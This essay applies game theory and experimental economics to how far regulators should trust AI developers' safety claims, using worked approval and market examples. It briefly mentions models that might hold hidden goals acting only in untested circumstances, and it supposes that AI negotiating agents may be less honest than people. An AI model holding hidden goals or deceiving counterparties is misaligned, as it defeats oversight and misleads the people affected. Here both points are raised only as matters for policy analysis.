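# Should Regulators Discount AI Developers' Unverifiable Safety Claims?

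## When a listener should discount a claim it cannot check

Information asymmetry is a situation in which one party knows something relevant that another does not. It is common in markets and regulation. For example, a used-car seller knows the car's faults, and a factory owner knows what the factory emits. The gap is unusually wide in artificial intelligence. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, holds the model, the training records and the results of internal tests, and it employs most of the people who understand them. Regulators, customers and rival companies see mainly what the developer chooses to publish, and much of that consists of the developer's own assurances that its systems are safe.

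Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how far listeners should believe a speaker whose claims they cannot check, usually with salesmen, financial analysts or expert advisers in mind. Discounting a claim means giving it less weight than the listener would if the speaker were known to be truthful, or, at the extreme, ignoring it. Credulity means believing a claim more than the speaker's incentives justify. A credulous regulator allows dangerous systems to be released, while a regulator that ignores every claim also loses the information in the true ones.

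In the simplest case, a developer tells a regulator that its new system is safe. The regulator must approve or refuse the release before it can find out whether the claim is true.

### Four kinds of claim

The claim that an AI system is "safe" is too broad to check all at once, and outsiders can test some of the narrower claims behind it much more fully than others.

The regulator can check some claims now. If a developer reports that its model refuses every request on a published list of dangerous ones, anyone with an account can send those requests and count the refusals. The developer's word adds almost nothing here, because the check is easy.

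Checking other claims requires inside access. A developer may report that its staff tested the model with the safeguards switched off and found nothing alarming, or that it monitors the AI agents it runs internally. The logs and test results that would settle such claims exist, but the developer decides who sees them.

Other claims can be tested only over time, by counting incidents. "Fewer than one serious accident in a million hours of use" is a forecast on the day of approval. No existing record could confirm it then, but a few years of use might.

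Finally, some claims cannot be checked by any current method. The standard example is the claim that a model has no hidden goals, meaning goals it would act on only in circumstances nobody has tried. Full access would not settle it, and the developer's own engineers are in much the same position as the regulator. So the developer's information advantage is smaller than it looks, and the developer may make the claim sincerely but with little evidence.

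A claim is unverifiable if the listener cannot check it at the time of the decision, whether because someone refuses access or because no method exists. For a regulator deciding on approval, this includes claims that can only be checked later. Gaining access solves the problem when access was refused. When a claim can be checked later, it helps to wait, with a penalty if the claim proves false. For claims about hidden goals, the regulator may have neither remedy.

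### How far a claim should move the regulator

Suppose that 70% of the systems that come before the regulator are safe. Approving a safe system is worth +10 to the public, approving an unsafe one is worth −40, and refusing a system is worth 0. With no other information, the regulator expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 from each approval, so it refuses them all. If it knew which systems were safe, it would approve only those and the public would gain 0.7 × 10 = 7 per applicant on average. The public loses that gain because the regulator can't tell which systems are safe, and the whole loss comes from refusing safe ones.

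Now let the developers speak. Say that every developer with a safe system claims safety, and that a share *m* of the developers with unsafe systems make the same claim. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a claimant's system really is safe:

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3*m*)

The regulator breaks even on an approval when that chance is 80%, since 0.8 × 10 = 0.2 × 40. The formula gives 80% when *m* is 7/12, or about 58%. Approving every claimant yields a net gain of 7 − 12*m* per applicant, which is positive only if fewer than 7/12 of the unsafe developers make the claim.

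| Unsafe developers who claim safety | Chance that a claimant's system is safe | Gain from approving claimants, per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | −5 |
| 58% (7/12) | 80% | 0 |
| 50% | 82% | +1 |
| 25% | 90% | +4 |
| 0% | 100% | +7 |

A listener who knew every speaker to be truthful would raise their estimate to 100%. The discount is the difference between 100% and the figure in the middle column. When every developer claims safety, including all the unsafe ones, the regulator's estimate stays at 70%, and ignoring the claim is correct. A claim is evidence of safety only to the extent that safe developers make it at a higher rate than unsafe ones. If some safe developers also make no claim, safe developers must claim safety at more than 12/7 times the rate of unsafe ones to meet the requirement.

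The share *m* includes honest mistakes, because a developer who wrongly believes its system is safe misleads the regulator as much as a liar does. If 30% of unsafe developers sincerely think their systems are safe, then at most about another 28% can lie before the claim stops being useful. When no current method can check a claim, honest mistakes may well outnumber lies.

The threshold also depends on the stakes. If the loss from an unsafe approval is 400 instead of 40, the gain from approving claimants becomes 7 − 120*m*, so approval is worthwhile only if fewer than 6% of unsafe developers make the claim. The same claim from the same company can therefore be good enough for a customer-service chatbot and far from good enough for a system that might help someone build a weapon, even if the regulator trusts the company equally in both cases.

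The same arithmetic applies to an audit, meaning a check by someone else who has access to non-public evidence. Suppose the auditor passes every safe system and catches a share *d* of the unsafe ones. Approving whatever passes then yields an average of 7 − 12(1 − *d*) per applicant, so the audit is useful only if it catches more than 5/12 of unsafe systems, about 42%. If it catches 40%, approving the systems that pass yields −0.2 per applicant, so the regulator would refuse them all, as it would without the audit. False alarms also reduce an audit's value. An auditor who catches half of the unsafe systems is worth +1 with no false alarms, but nothing if it also fails a fifth of the safe ones. These figures assume that the auditor reports what it finds, which depends on who pays it.

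Weak evidence can add up, however. Suppose 80% of unsafe developers make a certain claim, and an audit catches only 30% of unsafe systems. Neither justifies approval on its own. If the two are independent, an unsafe system gets past both 56% of the time, which is just under the 7/12 threshold, so approval is barely justified. But independence is a strong assumption, because a flaw subtle enough for the developer to miss is likely to get past the auditor too.

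### Talk that costs nothing

Developers choose the share *m*, and their choice depends on what they gain from being believed and what they lose by lying. The benchmark is what economists call cheap talk, a message that costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a better-informed sender and a rational receiver who knows which way the sender leans and whose action affects them both. They found that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender divides the possibilities into ranges and reveals only which range the truth falls in. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' interests get closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, later found incorrect statements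 in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a sound proof, so the theorem still holds.

For example, suppose the regulator chooses how widely to allow a system, from 0 (nowhere) to 1 (everywhere). The right breadth equals the system's quality, which is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and the developer always wants 0.1 more than that, which is its bias. The most informative equilibrium has two messages. Developers whose systems are below 0.3 send "low", and the regulator responds with the average of that group, 0.15. Those above 0.3 send "high" and get 0.65. A developer at exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so it has no preference, and every other developer strictly prefers the message meant for it. Finer categories are impossible because some developers near a boundary would claim the category above their own. If the bias were half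 as large, three categories would be possible. At a bias of 0.25, the developer's messages would convey no information.

Safety claims deserve less weight when the regulator must approve or refuse a system. If developers want approval whatever the state of their systems, every unsafe developer will send any message that wins it. The share *m* then goes to 1, and the regulator should ignore the message. People who call safety statements marketing have this case in mind.

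But a developer may not want every system approved. In *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, Sanesi and Vaccari (2026) analyze cheap talk about a yes/no decision in which the speaker also prefers refusal below some cut-off, though a more lenient one than the listener's. The speaker then truthfully separates the systems it wants released from those it does not, and the listener can follow the advice if the recommended group is good enough on average. In the approval example, an unsupported claim is enough to justify approval if more than 5/12 of unsafe systems are so bad that their own developers would not want them released, perhaps because a disaster would ruin the company too. Whether that holds depends on the developer's losses, which a regulator can investigate even when it cannot look inside the model.

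### Evidence that a developer can withhold but cannot fake

Verifiable disclosure is a different kind of communication, in which the speaker can withhold evidence but not forge it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) are the founding papers. Milgrom's main example is a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product, though he also mentions a regulated firm and its regulator. The salesman may report the data precisely, vaguely or not at all, but he may not misreport them, because a demonstration would expose him or the law forbids it. The buyer then decides how much to buy.

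Milgrom proves that the salesman ends up revealing everything that matters to the buyer. Suppose ten developers have test results from 1 (worst) to 10, and a regulator assumes that each silent developer has the average result of the silent group. If all ten keep quiet, each counts as 5.5, so the developer with a 10 does better by showing its result. The silent group now averages 5, so the developer with a 9 shows its result too, and so on down. Only the developer with a 1 has nothing to gain, and by then the regulator can infer its result from its silence. Economists call this unravelling. By the end, the buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman holds back, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism."

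Adverse inference means treating a failure to produce available evidence as a sign that the evidence is bad. Much depends on whether the listener knows the evidence is available. Milgrom's result requires that the buyer can tell when the salesman is concealing something, so that even the statement "I have told you everything" is checkable. He mentions, but does not explore, the case in which the buyer doesn't know how much data the salesman has.

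*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose tests sometimes come back inconclusive. He announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones. Sellers who learned nothing are also silent, so silence no longer proves that a product is bad.

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a system is safe when its developer shows no conclusive evidence of safety. Suppose again that the chance is 70% beforehand, that a developer with a safe system has such evidence with probability *e* and always shows it, and that a developer with an unsafe system never has any. After silence, the chance that the system is safe is 0.7(1 − *e*) / (0.7(1 − *e*) + 0.3). If every developer with a safe system would have the evidence, silence means that the system is unsafe. At *e* = 0.9 the chance is 19%, and at *e* = 0.5 it is 54%. If no method can produce the evidence, *e* is 0 and the chance stays at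 70%, because developers of safe and unsafe systems are equally unable to provide it.

Refusing to show test logs that any competent developer keeps should count heavily against a company, but being unable to prove that its AI has no hidden goals should not count against it at all. In the second case, the regulator still refuses approval because the stakes are high and the evidence is too thin to raise its confidence from 70% to the 80% it needs, but it thinks no worse of this developer than of any other. A company that is hiding something can overcome a refusal by opening its files, while one that lacks a method of proof can only wait for one or ask for a narrower approval with less at stake.

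A developer that doesn't want to share evidence has a reason to claim that it can't. To tell refusal from inability, the regulator needs to estimate *e*, which it can do without the developer's help by checking what records such companies normally keep, what rivals have handed over, and whether outside researchers have made the test work. If a third of safe developers would withhold a document to protect trade secrets, its absence is weaker evidence that a developer is unsafe, but letting developers share it confidentially with an auditor removes most of that excuse.

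Disclosure costs can also discourage senders from revealing evidence when others reveal more. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that this can leave the receiver worse off with extra informed senders or better outside information. When the cost falls on concealment instead, each sender reveals more as others reveal more, under the conditions they study. This is a reason to raise the cost of concealing evidence and lower the cost of disclosing it.

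Unravelling is also weaker when the listener can only approve or refuse. In Milgrom's model a slightly better product sells slightly more, so every seller wants to show that it is better than the one just below it. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that with a yes/no choice a high-quality seller may not mind being grouped with some worse ones, as long as the answer is yes. If quality comes in many fine grades, the speaker can do as well as if it had chosen in advance, for its own benefit, how information would reach the listener.

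The approval example illustrates that outcome. Suppose that safety varies by degrees and that developers can prove statements such as "fewer than *N* failures per million tasks". They settle on an *N* that all the safe systems and the best 7/12 of the unsafe ones can meet. Every statement is true and backed by evidence. The regulator approves 87.5% of applicants and gains nothing on average, because the losses from unsafe approvals cancel the gains from safe ones. No safe developer has a reason to offer anything more precise.

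In another equilibrium of the same game, the regulator assumes that any vague statement describes the worst system consistent with it. Developers then reveal everything, and the regulator gets its payoff of 7. I think the two outcomes differ because of what the regulator has led developers to expect, so it benefits from announcing the precision it requires before applications arrive.

Regulators also have limited time. Milgrom considers a similar limit in a second version of his model, where the buyer can absorb only some of the data. The salesman shows the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst piece shown. A regulator that reads a developer's selected test results can make the same assumption about the results it was not shown.

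An opponent with evidence helps even more. In Sanesi and Vaccari's disclosure case, two informed sources with opposite biases lead the listener to the right decision in every equilibrium, because the source that benefits from the truth can prove it. An AI developer's rival or critic could play that part, but only with access to the same facts.

### Claims that everybody inflates

Most safety claims fall somewhere between cheap talk, where exaggerating carries no penalty, and verifiable disclosure, where claims can be proved. A developer can exaggerate, but it faces some penalty for doing so. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the two main approaches in earlier theory. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, model cases between the two.

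In the cheap-talk model, a rational listener corrects for the speaker's bias and is right on average. Yet financial analysts' recommendations are too optimistic, and some investors are misled by them. The model accounts for this if speakers have legal, technical or moral reasons not to lie, or if some listeners are naive and take claims literally.

In the version with naive listeners, the truth is *x* and listeners want their actions to match it. The speaker wants their average action to be *x* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. A share *α* of listeners believe whatever they hear, and the rest work out the truth. If the speaker claims *m*, the average action is *αm* + (1 − *α*)*x*, which equals *x* + *b* when *m* = *x* + *b*/*α*. With a bias of 1 and a quarter of listeners naive, the speaker overstates by 4. Sophisticated listeners subtract 4 and get the truth, while naive ones are wrong by 4.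 The speaker exaggerates more when fewer listeners are naive, because it has to mislead each naive listener further to reach the same average.

A skilled regulator may lose nothing from inflated claims while the public loses a lot, so its ability to see through them is no reason to tolerate them. Kartik and colleagues use this argument to support requiring banks to separate research from investment banking, which protects naive investors and leaves sophisticated ones as well informed as before. Discounting also hurts developers that don't inflate their claims. A developer that reports exactly *x* to an audience used to subtracting 4 looks worse than it is. Once inflation is customary, an honest company has to inflate too or find some other way to prove itself.

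When the model has lying costs instead of naive listeners, the amount of inflation depends on the speaker's bias and on how steeply the cost rises. In the worked example, the overstatement grows with *x* towards a ceiling of *b*/*k*, where *b* is the bias and *k* is the severity of the cost, so doubling the severity halves the ceiling.

A listener can reliably recover the truth from an exaggerated claim only if the scale has no upper limit, so that a safer developer can always claim a bit more. On a scale with a top, claims distinguish developers only up to a point, beyond which different developers make the same claim. Safety claims reach the top quickly. An informed reader can scale down an overstated number of testing hours, but not a claim of "no hidden goals". For claims of that sort, the regulator has to ask again how many unsafe developers make them.

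Approve-or-refuse decisions produce another kind of bunching, as in a numerical example from Sanesi and Vaccari. The listener wants to approve anything with quality above 0. The speaker gains its quality plus 0.8 from approval and loses 17.5 times the square of any exaggeration. In the most lenient equilibrium, every speaker with quality between −0.1 and 0.1 reports exactly 0.1, and the listener approves. The speaker at −0.1 breaks even, because it gains 0.7 from approval and loses 0.7 by exaggerating its quality by 0.2.

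A stricter listener can avoid mistakes by accepting only claims of at least 0.214. By the same formulas, a speaker at exactly 0 would find it worthwhile to claim up to about 0.214, so nobody below 0 would gain by lying to meet that threshold. Speakers just above 0 then have to exaggerate to be accepted, and the listener would refuse one who honestly reported 0.15. Both the strict and lenient outcomes are equilibria, and the selection rule that Sanesi and Vaccari propose picks the lenient one.

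### When honesty pays

Some speakers tell the truth without any threat. Eilat and Neeman (2023) note research showing that dishonesty often carries a cost of its own, apart from whatever it gains. A regulator can hardly build a licensing scheme on that, so it needs to know when a purely self-interested developer would be honest. The honesty condition is

chance of being caught × penalty ≥ gain from lying

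Say that approval is worth 6 to a developer with an unsafe system. If the chance of being caught is one in four, the penalty has to be at least 24. At one in a hundred it has to be 600. Companies can only lose what they have, so past some point a bigger fine on paper changes nothing and the regulator has to raise the chance of detection. (If catching the lie also cancels the gain, the condition is slightly easier to meet: 18 in place of 24.)

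The four kinds of claim differ mainly in the chance that a false claim is penalized. For claims the regulator can check now, the chance is close to 1, and small penalties are enough to deter false claims. For claims that need inside access to check, it depends on audits, whistleblowers and the courts. For claims that only incidents can test, someone has to be harmed and trace the harm to the false statement while the company still exists and can pay. For claims that no method can check, the chance is near 0 and no penalty a company could pay would be enough, so these claims need a heavy discount even in a country with severe laws.

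The regulator can tolerate some lying. Approving claimants is worthwhile as long as fewer than 7/12 of unsafe developers claim safety, so the condition has to hold for just over 5/12 of them. But penalties deter only people who know they are lying. If the law punishes every false statement, including sincere ones, cautious developers with safe systems may stop making claims. Suppose a harsh rule cuts the claim rate to 30% among unsafe developers and 50% among safe ones. Approving claimants then yields a net benefit of 7 × 0.5 − 12 × 0.3 = −0.1, so the claim is no longer useful to the regulator.

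A developer can also volunteer for the penalty. This would be a costly signal, an action or statement that is believable because it would be too expensive for a speaker who was lying, such as a warranty. Suppose a developer promises to pay 20 if a serious incident happens within a year, and the chance of an incident is 2% for a safe system and 40% for an unsafe one. The promise costs a safe developer 0.4 on average. It costs an unsafe developer 8, which is more than the 6 that developer gains from approval. Only the safe developer makes the offer, so the regulator can tell which developer is safe without seeing the test results.

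Reputation is an imperfect substitute for fines, because a decision-maker may not carry out a threat to ignore an expert who has lied. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2026) studies an expert who repeatedly advises the same decision-maker, with the truth coming out after each round. The threat to ignore a caught liar forever would keep the expert honest if the expert believed it. But ignoring the only expert also hurts the decision-maker, so after a lie both would rather renegotiate. When they can, the decision-maker cannot get close to its best outcome. The best it can get is a compromise in which the expert tells the truth and the decision-maker doesn't use all of it to its own advantage.

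A regulator that depends on one developer for its information is in roughly this position. To keep the developer candid, it may have to approve a few systems it would rather refuse. The result assumes that the decision-maker has no other source. Auditors, whistleblowers and rival companies make a regulator's threat to stop listening to the developer more believable.

### Whose gains the regulator counts

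The analysis so far judges outcomes only by what the listener gains. Welfare, the total gain to all parties however they divide it, also includes the developer's gain, so the two standards can lead to different conclusions.

If the regulator approves every system in the running example, the public loses 5 per applicant on average and the developer gains 6, for a net gain of 1. A regulator that looks after the public would refuse them all. Someone who adds up everyone's gains and losses, and can't tell the systems apart, would approve them all. By that measure, a lie that wins approval for every system does a little good.

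The example from Sanesi and Vaccari has the same feature with better information. When the speaker gets the systems between −0.1 and 0 approved, the listener loses about 0.002. The parties together, including a third one that leans against approval, gain about 0.022 from those approvals and lose about 0.019 to lying costs. The net gain is around 0.2% of the total, so the example proves that the two standards can give different answers but doesn't suggest that the gap is large. The result reverses when the opposing party's stake is large enough.

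How much this should trouble a regulator depends on the source of the developer's gain. If customers would otherwise have spent the money on a rival's product, the gain is a transfer and adds nothing to the total. If the gain reflects a service that people value and that the public's +10 leaves out, it should be included in the total. Whatever the total, most regulators are not allowed to offset harm to people who never bought the product against a company's revenue.

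The divergence also matters when a regulator disbelieves every developer and refuses every application. With full information, its approvals would be worth 7 per applicant to the public and another 4.2 to developers with safe systems. Refusing everyone forgoes all 11.2, but a regulator that considers only the public's benefit would count the loss as 7.

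## Bargaining and market experiments with people

A regulator that refuses every application never learns which systems were safe, so it can't measure the benefits lost through its distrust. Experimenters can measure such losses in the laboratory. In a typical game, the experimenter gives participants secret information, pays them according to the deals they make, and compares those deals with the ones they would have made if everybody had known everything. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains that participants obtain. An efficient market can still leave one side badly off, so the split of the gains needs separate attention.

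### Trades that private information prevents

In a simple example of bargaining, a seller and a buyer negotiate over a single object. Each has a reservation price, which is the lowest price the seller would accept or the highest the buyer would pay, and neither knows the other's. Both prices are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100, and a trade is worthwhile whenever the buyer's price is higher. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no bargaining procedure, even one that begins with hours of talk, can bring about every worthwhile trade if both sides are self-interested, either can walk away, and no outsider adds money.

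The obstacle is that buyers and sellers must be paid to be honest. A seller who would accept $20 can pretend to need $40, and will admit to $20 only if doing so leaves them at least as well off. Keeping all possible sellers honest while every worthwhile trade goes through costs an average of $16.67 per bargain, and keeping buyers honest costs another $16.67. But worthwhile trades produce only $16.67 per bargain on average, because half of the pairs have nothing to gain from trading. An outsider would have to cover the remaining $16.67.

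Without that subsidy, the best procedure completes only the trades in which the buyer's reservation price exceeds the seller's by at least $25. A simple game can achieve this. Both sides name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of its reservation price plus $25, and the buyer offers two thirds of its own plus $8.33. A seller who would accept $50 therefore asks for $58.33 and a buyer who would pay $70 offers $55, so they miss a trade worth $20. Across all pairs, 44% of the worthwhile trades fail. These are the least valuable ones, so only about 16% of the possible gains are lost, and no procedure can achieve more than about 84%.

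The ceiling depends on the assumptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller values the item at either $1 or $4 and the buyer values it at either $0 or $3. A fixed price of $2 completes every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties can also trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if gaining or losing money changes their preferences enough. Those effects are probably small for the sums at stake in a laboratory.

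### Talk that moves the price

Talk can't raise self-interested bargainers' gains above the ceiling, but *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed that it can still change their behavior. Sounding keen gets a bargainer a worse price but makes a deal more likely, which suits those with the most to gain from a deal.

Suppose a seller who says "I want to sell quickly" gets $60 with a 90% chance of a sale, while one who says "my price is firm" gets $80 with a 50% chance. A seller who would accept any price expects to gain $54 from sounding keen and $40 from sounding firm. A seller with a reservation price of $50 expects to gain $9 from sounding keen and $15 from sounding firm. Sellers with reservation prices below $35 therefore say they want to sell quickly and those above it say their price is firm, so the buyer can believe either statement without checking it.

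Backus, Blake and Tadelis studied millions of online bargaining exchanges in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (2019). Items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8% to 12% lower than other items but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use round numbers to show that they will cut the price for a faster sale. In the laboratory, Onderstal, Shalvi and Soraperra found in *Competition modulates buyers’ reaction to sellers’ cheap talk* (2023) that sellers' non-binding price requests helped close deals in which there was little to gain, but were less informative when there was competition.

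In these cases the message is credible because the speaker loses something once the listener believes it. A developer that wants approval gives up sales by saying "Our system isn't ready for use in hospitals," so a regulator should discount that claim much less than "Our system is safe," which has no such drawback for the developer.

### When people talk first

In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) tested the ceiling with people. Buyers and sellers with secret valuations bargained without prior communication, after exchanging written messages, or after talking face to face. People in games of this kind have typically bid much as the equilibrium above predicts when they can't communicate first. In this study, the pairs who communicated did better than any equilibrium allows, especially those who talked face to face.

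Valley and colleagues traced the improvement to "dyadic" strategies, in which the pair agree on a single price that reflects both valuations, then both name it. The seller with a $50 limit and the buyer with a $70 limit might agree on $60, and the deal that failed above would go through. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, notes that written messages also often helped pairs exceed the Myerson-Satterthwaite limit.

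McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman (2003), in *Dyadic processes of disclosure and reciprocity in bargaining*, used the same three conditions and reported 98% efficiency when the parties could talk. They attribute this to one side revealing something true and the other answering in kind. The two research teams overlap, so this is not fully independent confirmation. But Saran (2009), in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining*, also describes a consistent finding that people who can talk before this game beat the limit.

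Economists attribute the finding to honesty, which the standard model leaves out. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, see the first version of the Valley experiment as a sign that some people tell the truth even when they would gain by lying. Saran finds that a small share of players who always reveal their valuations is enough to reconcile the theory with the data, even if everyone else uses the conversation to take a tougher bargaining position.

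Possajennikov and Saran (2018), in *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, tested a bargaining game in which full efficiency was theoretically possible. Participants fell short of it, and face-to-face talk reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

In these games, players would miss good trades if they ignored what the other side says. Lying also does limited damage. Suppose the seller with a limit of $50 claims $60, the buyer honestly says $70, and they agree on $65. The lie moves $5 from the buyer to the seller, but the trade still happens and the buyer still profits. If the seller claims $75, there is no deal and both lose their profit.

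A seller's lie about the lowest price they will accept does little damage, because the buyer knows what the object is worth to them and never has to pay more than that. A safety claim is about the product itself, so a buyer who believes a false one can end up with something worth far less than they paid.

### Markets where only the seller knows the quality

In *Cheap Talk, Fraud, and Adverse Selection in Financial Markets*, Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz (1999) studied a market of the second kind. Sellers knew the true quality of each asset, and buyers knew only how common each quality was. In one version of the market, sellers could not communicate. In another, they could announce any set of qualities, such as "high" or "medium or high", whether or not it was true. In the third, an antifraud rule required the announced set to include the true quality, though sellers could still be vague.

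Efficiency was higher when sellers could make unrestricted claims than when they could send no messages. But sellers often exaggerated, and buyers relied on their claims and often overpaid, so the gain came at the buyers' expense. An antifraud rule raised efficiency further and ended this transfer from buyers to sellers.

An invented market with the same pattern shows how the total can rise while one side loses. Half the assets are good, worth $60 to their owners and $80 to buyers. The rest are bad, worth $10 to their owners and $20 to buyers. An average asset is worth $50 to a buyer, less than the owner of a good asset will accept, so without messages only bad assets sell, at $15. Once owners can claim anything, they all say "good". Suppose half the buyers believe them and pay $70, while the rest ignore the claims and trade as before. Under an antifraud rule, only owners of good assets can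 say "good", and buyers assume that any vaguer statement describes a bad asset.

| Market | Total gain per asset | Buyers' share | Sellers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $5.00 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Any claim allowed, half of buyers believe it | $10.00 | −$8.75 | $18.75 |
| Claim must include the true quality | $15.00 | $7.50 | $7.50 |

Buyers are right to ignore the claims. Those who do gain $2.50 per asset on average, while those who believe them lose $20. But this caution also prevents good trades that would have been worth $10 per asset. Without the rule, each buyer must accept one of these losses. Enforcing it removes both, as long as buyers are suspicious of vague statements.

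Sellers in Forsythe and colleagues' experiment frequently exaggerated, but most sellers in another experiment were honest. *Deception and price in a market with asymmetric information* describes a market where sellers declared the quality of their goods and faced no sanction for lying. Those who lied asked for lower prices than the honest sellers, perhaps to limit the harm to the buyer, although there was no evidence of such a price cut when they knew the buyer.

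An overall honesty rate can mislead, however. A regulator needs the rate among the speakers who have a reason to lie.

A market can also give those speakers a reason to be truthful. *Meet the lemons* (Siegenthaler, 2017) reports an experiment on how cheap talk overcomes adverse selection, in which hidden quality drives good products out of a market. Sellers in the experiment might fail to find a buyer. Those with low-quality goods could claim high quality and get a better price if they sold, or admit the low quality and be more likely to find a buyer. This trade-off allows an equilibrium in which sellers' claims are partly informative and the market is substantially more efficient than it is without them.

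In the invented market, the owner of a bad asset makes $5 by selling it honestly and $60 by selling it as good. If an honest owner finds a buyer 90% of the time, honesty makes $4.50 on average, so it is more profitable than lying only if a liar finds a buyer less than 7.5% of the time.

Regulators normally refuse a developer that admits its system is unsafe, so developers have no reason to admit it. A regulator could create a trade-off by approving narrow uses quickly and taking longer to decide on broad ones. Developers with doubts about their own systems might then apply for narrow uses, and the regulator would learn something from that choice that it can't learn from their safety statements.

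### How much people believe

In *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006), Cai and Wang tested a simple version of Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model, with a limited set of states, messages and actions. One player knew the state and sent a message, and the other chose an action that affected both players. Senders revealed more of the truth than the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on the messages more than they should have.

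Average payoffs were nevertheless very close to the prediction for senders, receivers and both groups combined. Receivers were more trusting than the theory recommends, but this had little effect on their average payoffs because senders were also more honest. If senders had been as dishonest as the model assumes, the same trust would have greatly reduced receivers' payoffs.

In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese participants, in a game with three states and in an earlier one with five. They sorted participants by how many steps of strategic reasoning each person seemed to take. In such models, reasoning starts from a speaker who simply tells the truth, and each step moves further from that. A company that prepares its safety statements with lawyers and public-relations staff has probably taken more steps than a student in a laboratory,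 so its statements may be less candid than these results suggest.

People can also distrust others more than the facts justify. *Truth and Trust in Communication* describes a game in which an informed adviser, who could gain by lying, sent a message to a decision maker. Before the game, the experimenters put the participants in either a cooperative or a competitive context. The advisers were no less honest in the competitive context, but the decision makers trusted them less. A regulator that dismisses a company's statements because relations have turned hostile may be making the same mistake.

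People are also too trusting when a speaker stays silent. Unravelling depends on listeners assuming the worst about anything a speaker withholds. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption with senders who could reveal a fact or keep quiet. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. They predicted receivers' responses quite accurately, and how much they withheld depended on those predictions.

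Feedback matters because each correction changes who stays silent. Suppose the ten developers have test results from 1 to 10 and the regulator credits every silent one with a 5. Those with results from 1 to 4 stay silent, and since they average 2.5, the regulator overrates them by 2.5 points. If it later learns the true results and lowers its guess to 2.5, the developers with a 3 or a 4 will start to disclose. The silent ones then average 1.5, and the next correction leaves only the developer with a 1. But a regulator seldom learns what a silent company was hiding, so it may keep overrating silent developers. A written rule that missing evidence counts as bad evidence would make it suitably skeptical of silence without years of feedback, at least for evidence that any competent developer has.

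### Announcements of intent

Crawford's survey also covers experiments on claims about what the speaker will do. In one set, pairs of players chose between a safe option and a joint project that paid the most if both joined. Without communication, almost no pairs reached the best outcome. When one player could announce a non-binding intention, 53% of pairs did, and when both could, 90% did.

Clark, Kay and Sefton, whose work Crawford also discusses, got a similar result in their first game. Talk worked there because a player who planned to play safe had nothing to gain by claiming they would join the project. In the second game, each player strictly preferred the other to join, whether or not they planned to join themselves. Players announced that they would join just as often as before, but the announcements were far less credible. A developer that wants approval whether or not its system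 is safe is in the same position as the players in the second game.

### What changes when the subject is safety

In all of these games, only the players win or lose. When a buyer overpays for a bad asset, the extra money goes to the seller, so their total gain is the same as at a fair price. This is how believing false claims could raise efficiency in the asset market. An unsafe approval is different because it can hurt people who were never part of the deal, without a matching gain for anyone else.

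In the previous section's approval example, believing every developer yields a total gain of only 1 per applicant if an unsafe system does 40 of harm. The total turns negative once the harm exceeds about 43, and at a harm of 400 it is a loss of 107 per applicant. So the finding that trust increases the total gain carries over to approval decisions only where the possible harm is modest.

Face-to-face talk helped buyers and sellers find deals that suited both, but a developer and its customer could use the same kind of talk to agree on a deal that endangers other people. Greater efficiency between the two would then mean more harm. A regulator is supposed to represent those people. If its officials develop the kind of reciprocity with a developer that McGinn and colleagues observed, the developer may gain at the public's expense.

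The antifraud rule is also hard to copy because the experimenter knows the quality of every asset and can block a false statement before anyone hears it. A regulator comes close to that only for claims it can check immediately. The sellers in the experiment also knew the truth about their assets, whereas a developer can be sincerely wrong about its own system. A ban on lying would not prevent such mistakes.

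Reputation may not keep developers honest about claims that regulators can't check, even though the two deal with each other repeatedly. *The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2021) reports a repeated game in which the uninformed player could detect some lies afterwards but not others. People with a reputation to protect still lied, but they replaced lies that could be exposed with lies they could deny. By the same logic, a developer under scrutiny could report its incident counts carefully and still exaggerate its claims about whether a model has hidden goals. A good record on claims the regulator can check is therefore weak evidence that the developer's other claims are true.

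## Bargaining experiments with AI agents

People who could talk before bargaining did better than theory predicts for purely self-interested players, which economists attribute to honesty. AI agents may be less honest, and companies already let them negotiate. Walmart uses them for minor contracts with thousands of suppliers, as Liang and Xu note in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). In these experiments, an AI agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, acting for a buyer, a seller or some other party. Agents are also convenient subjects, because researchers can run thousands of negotiations, control what each side knows, and train the agents to pursue profit.

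### Haggling over groceries

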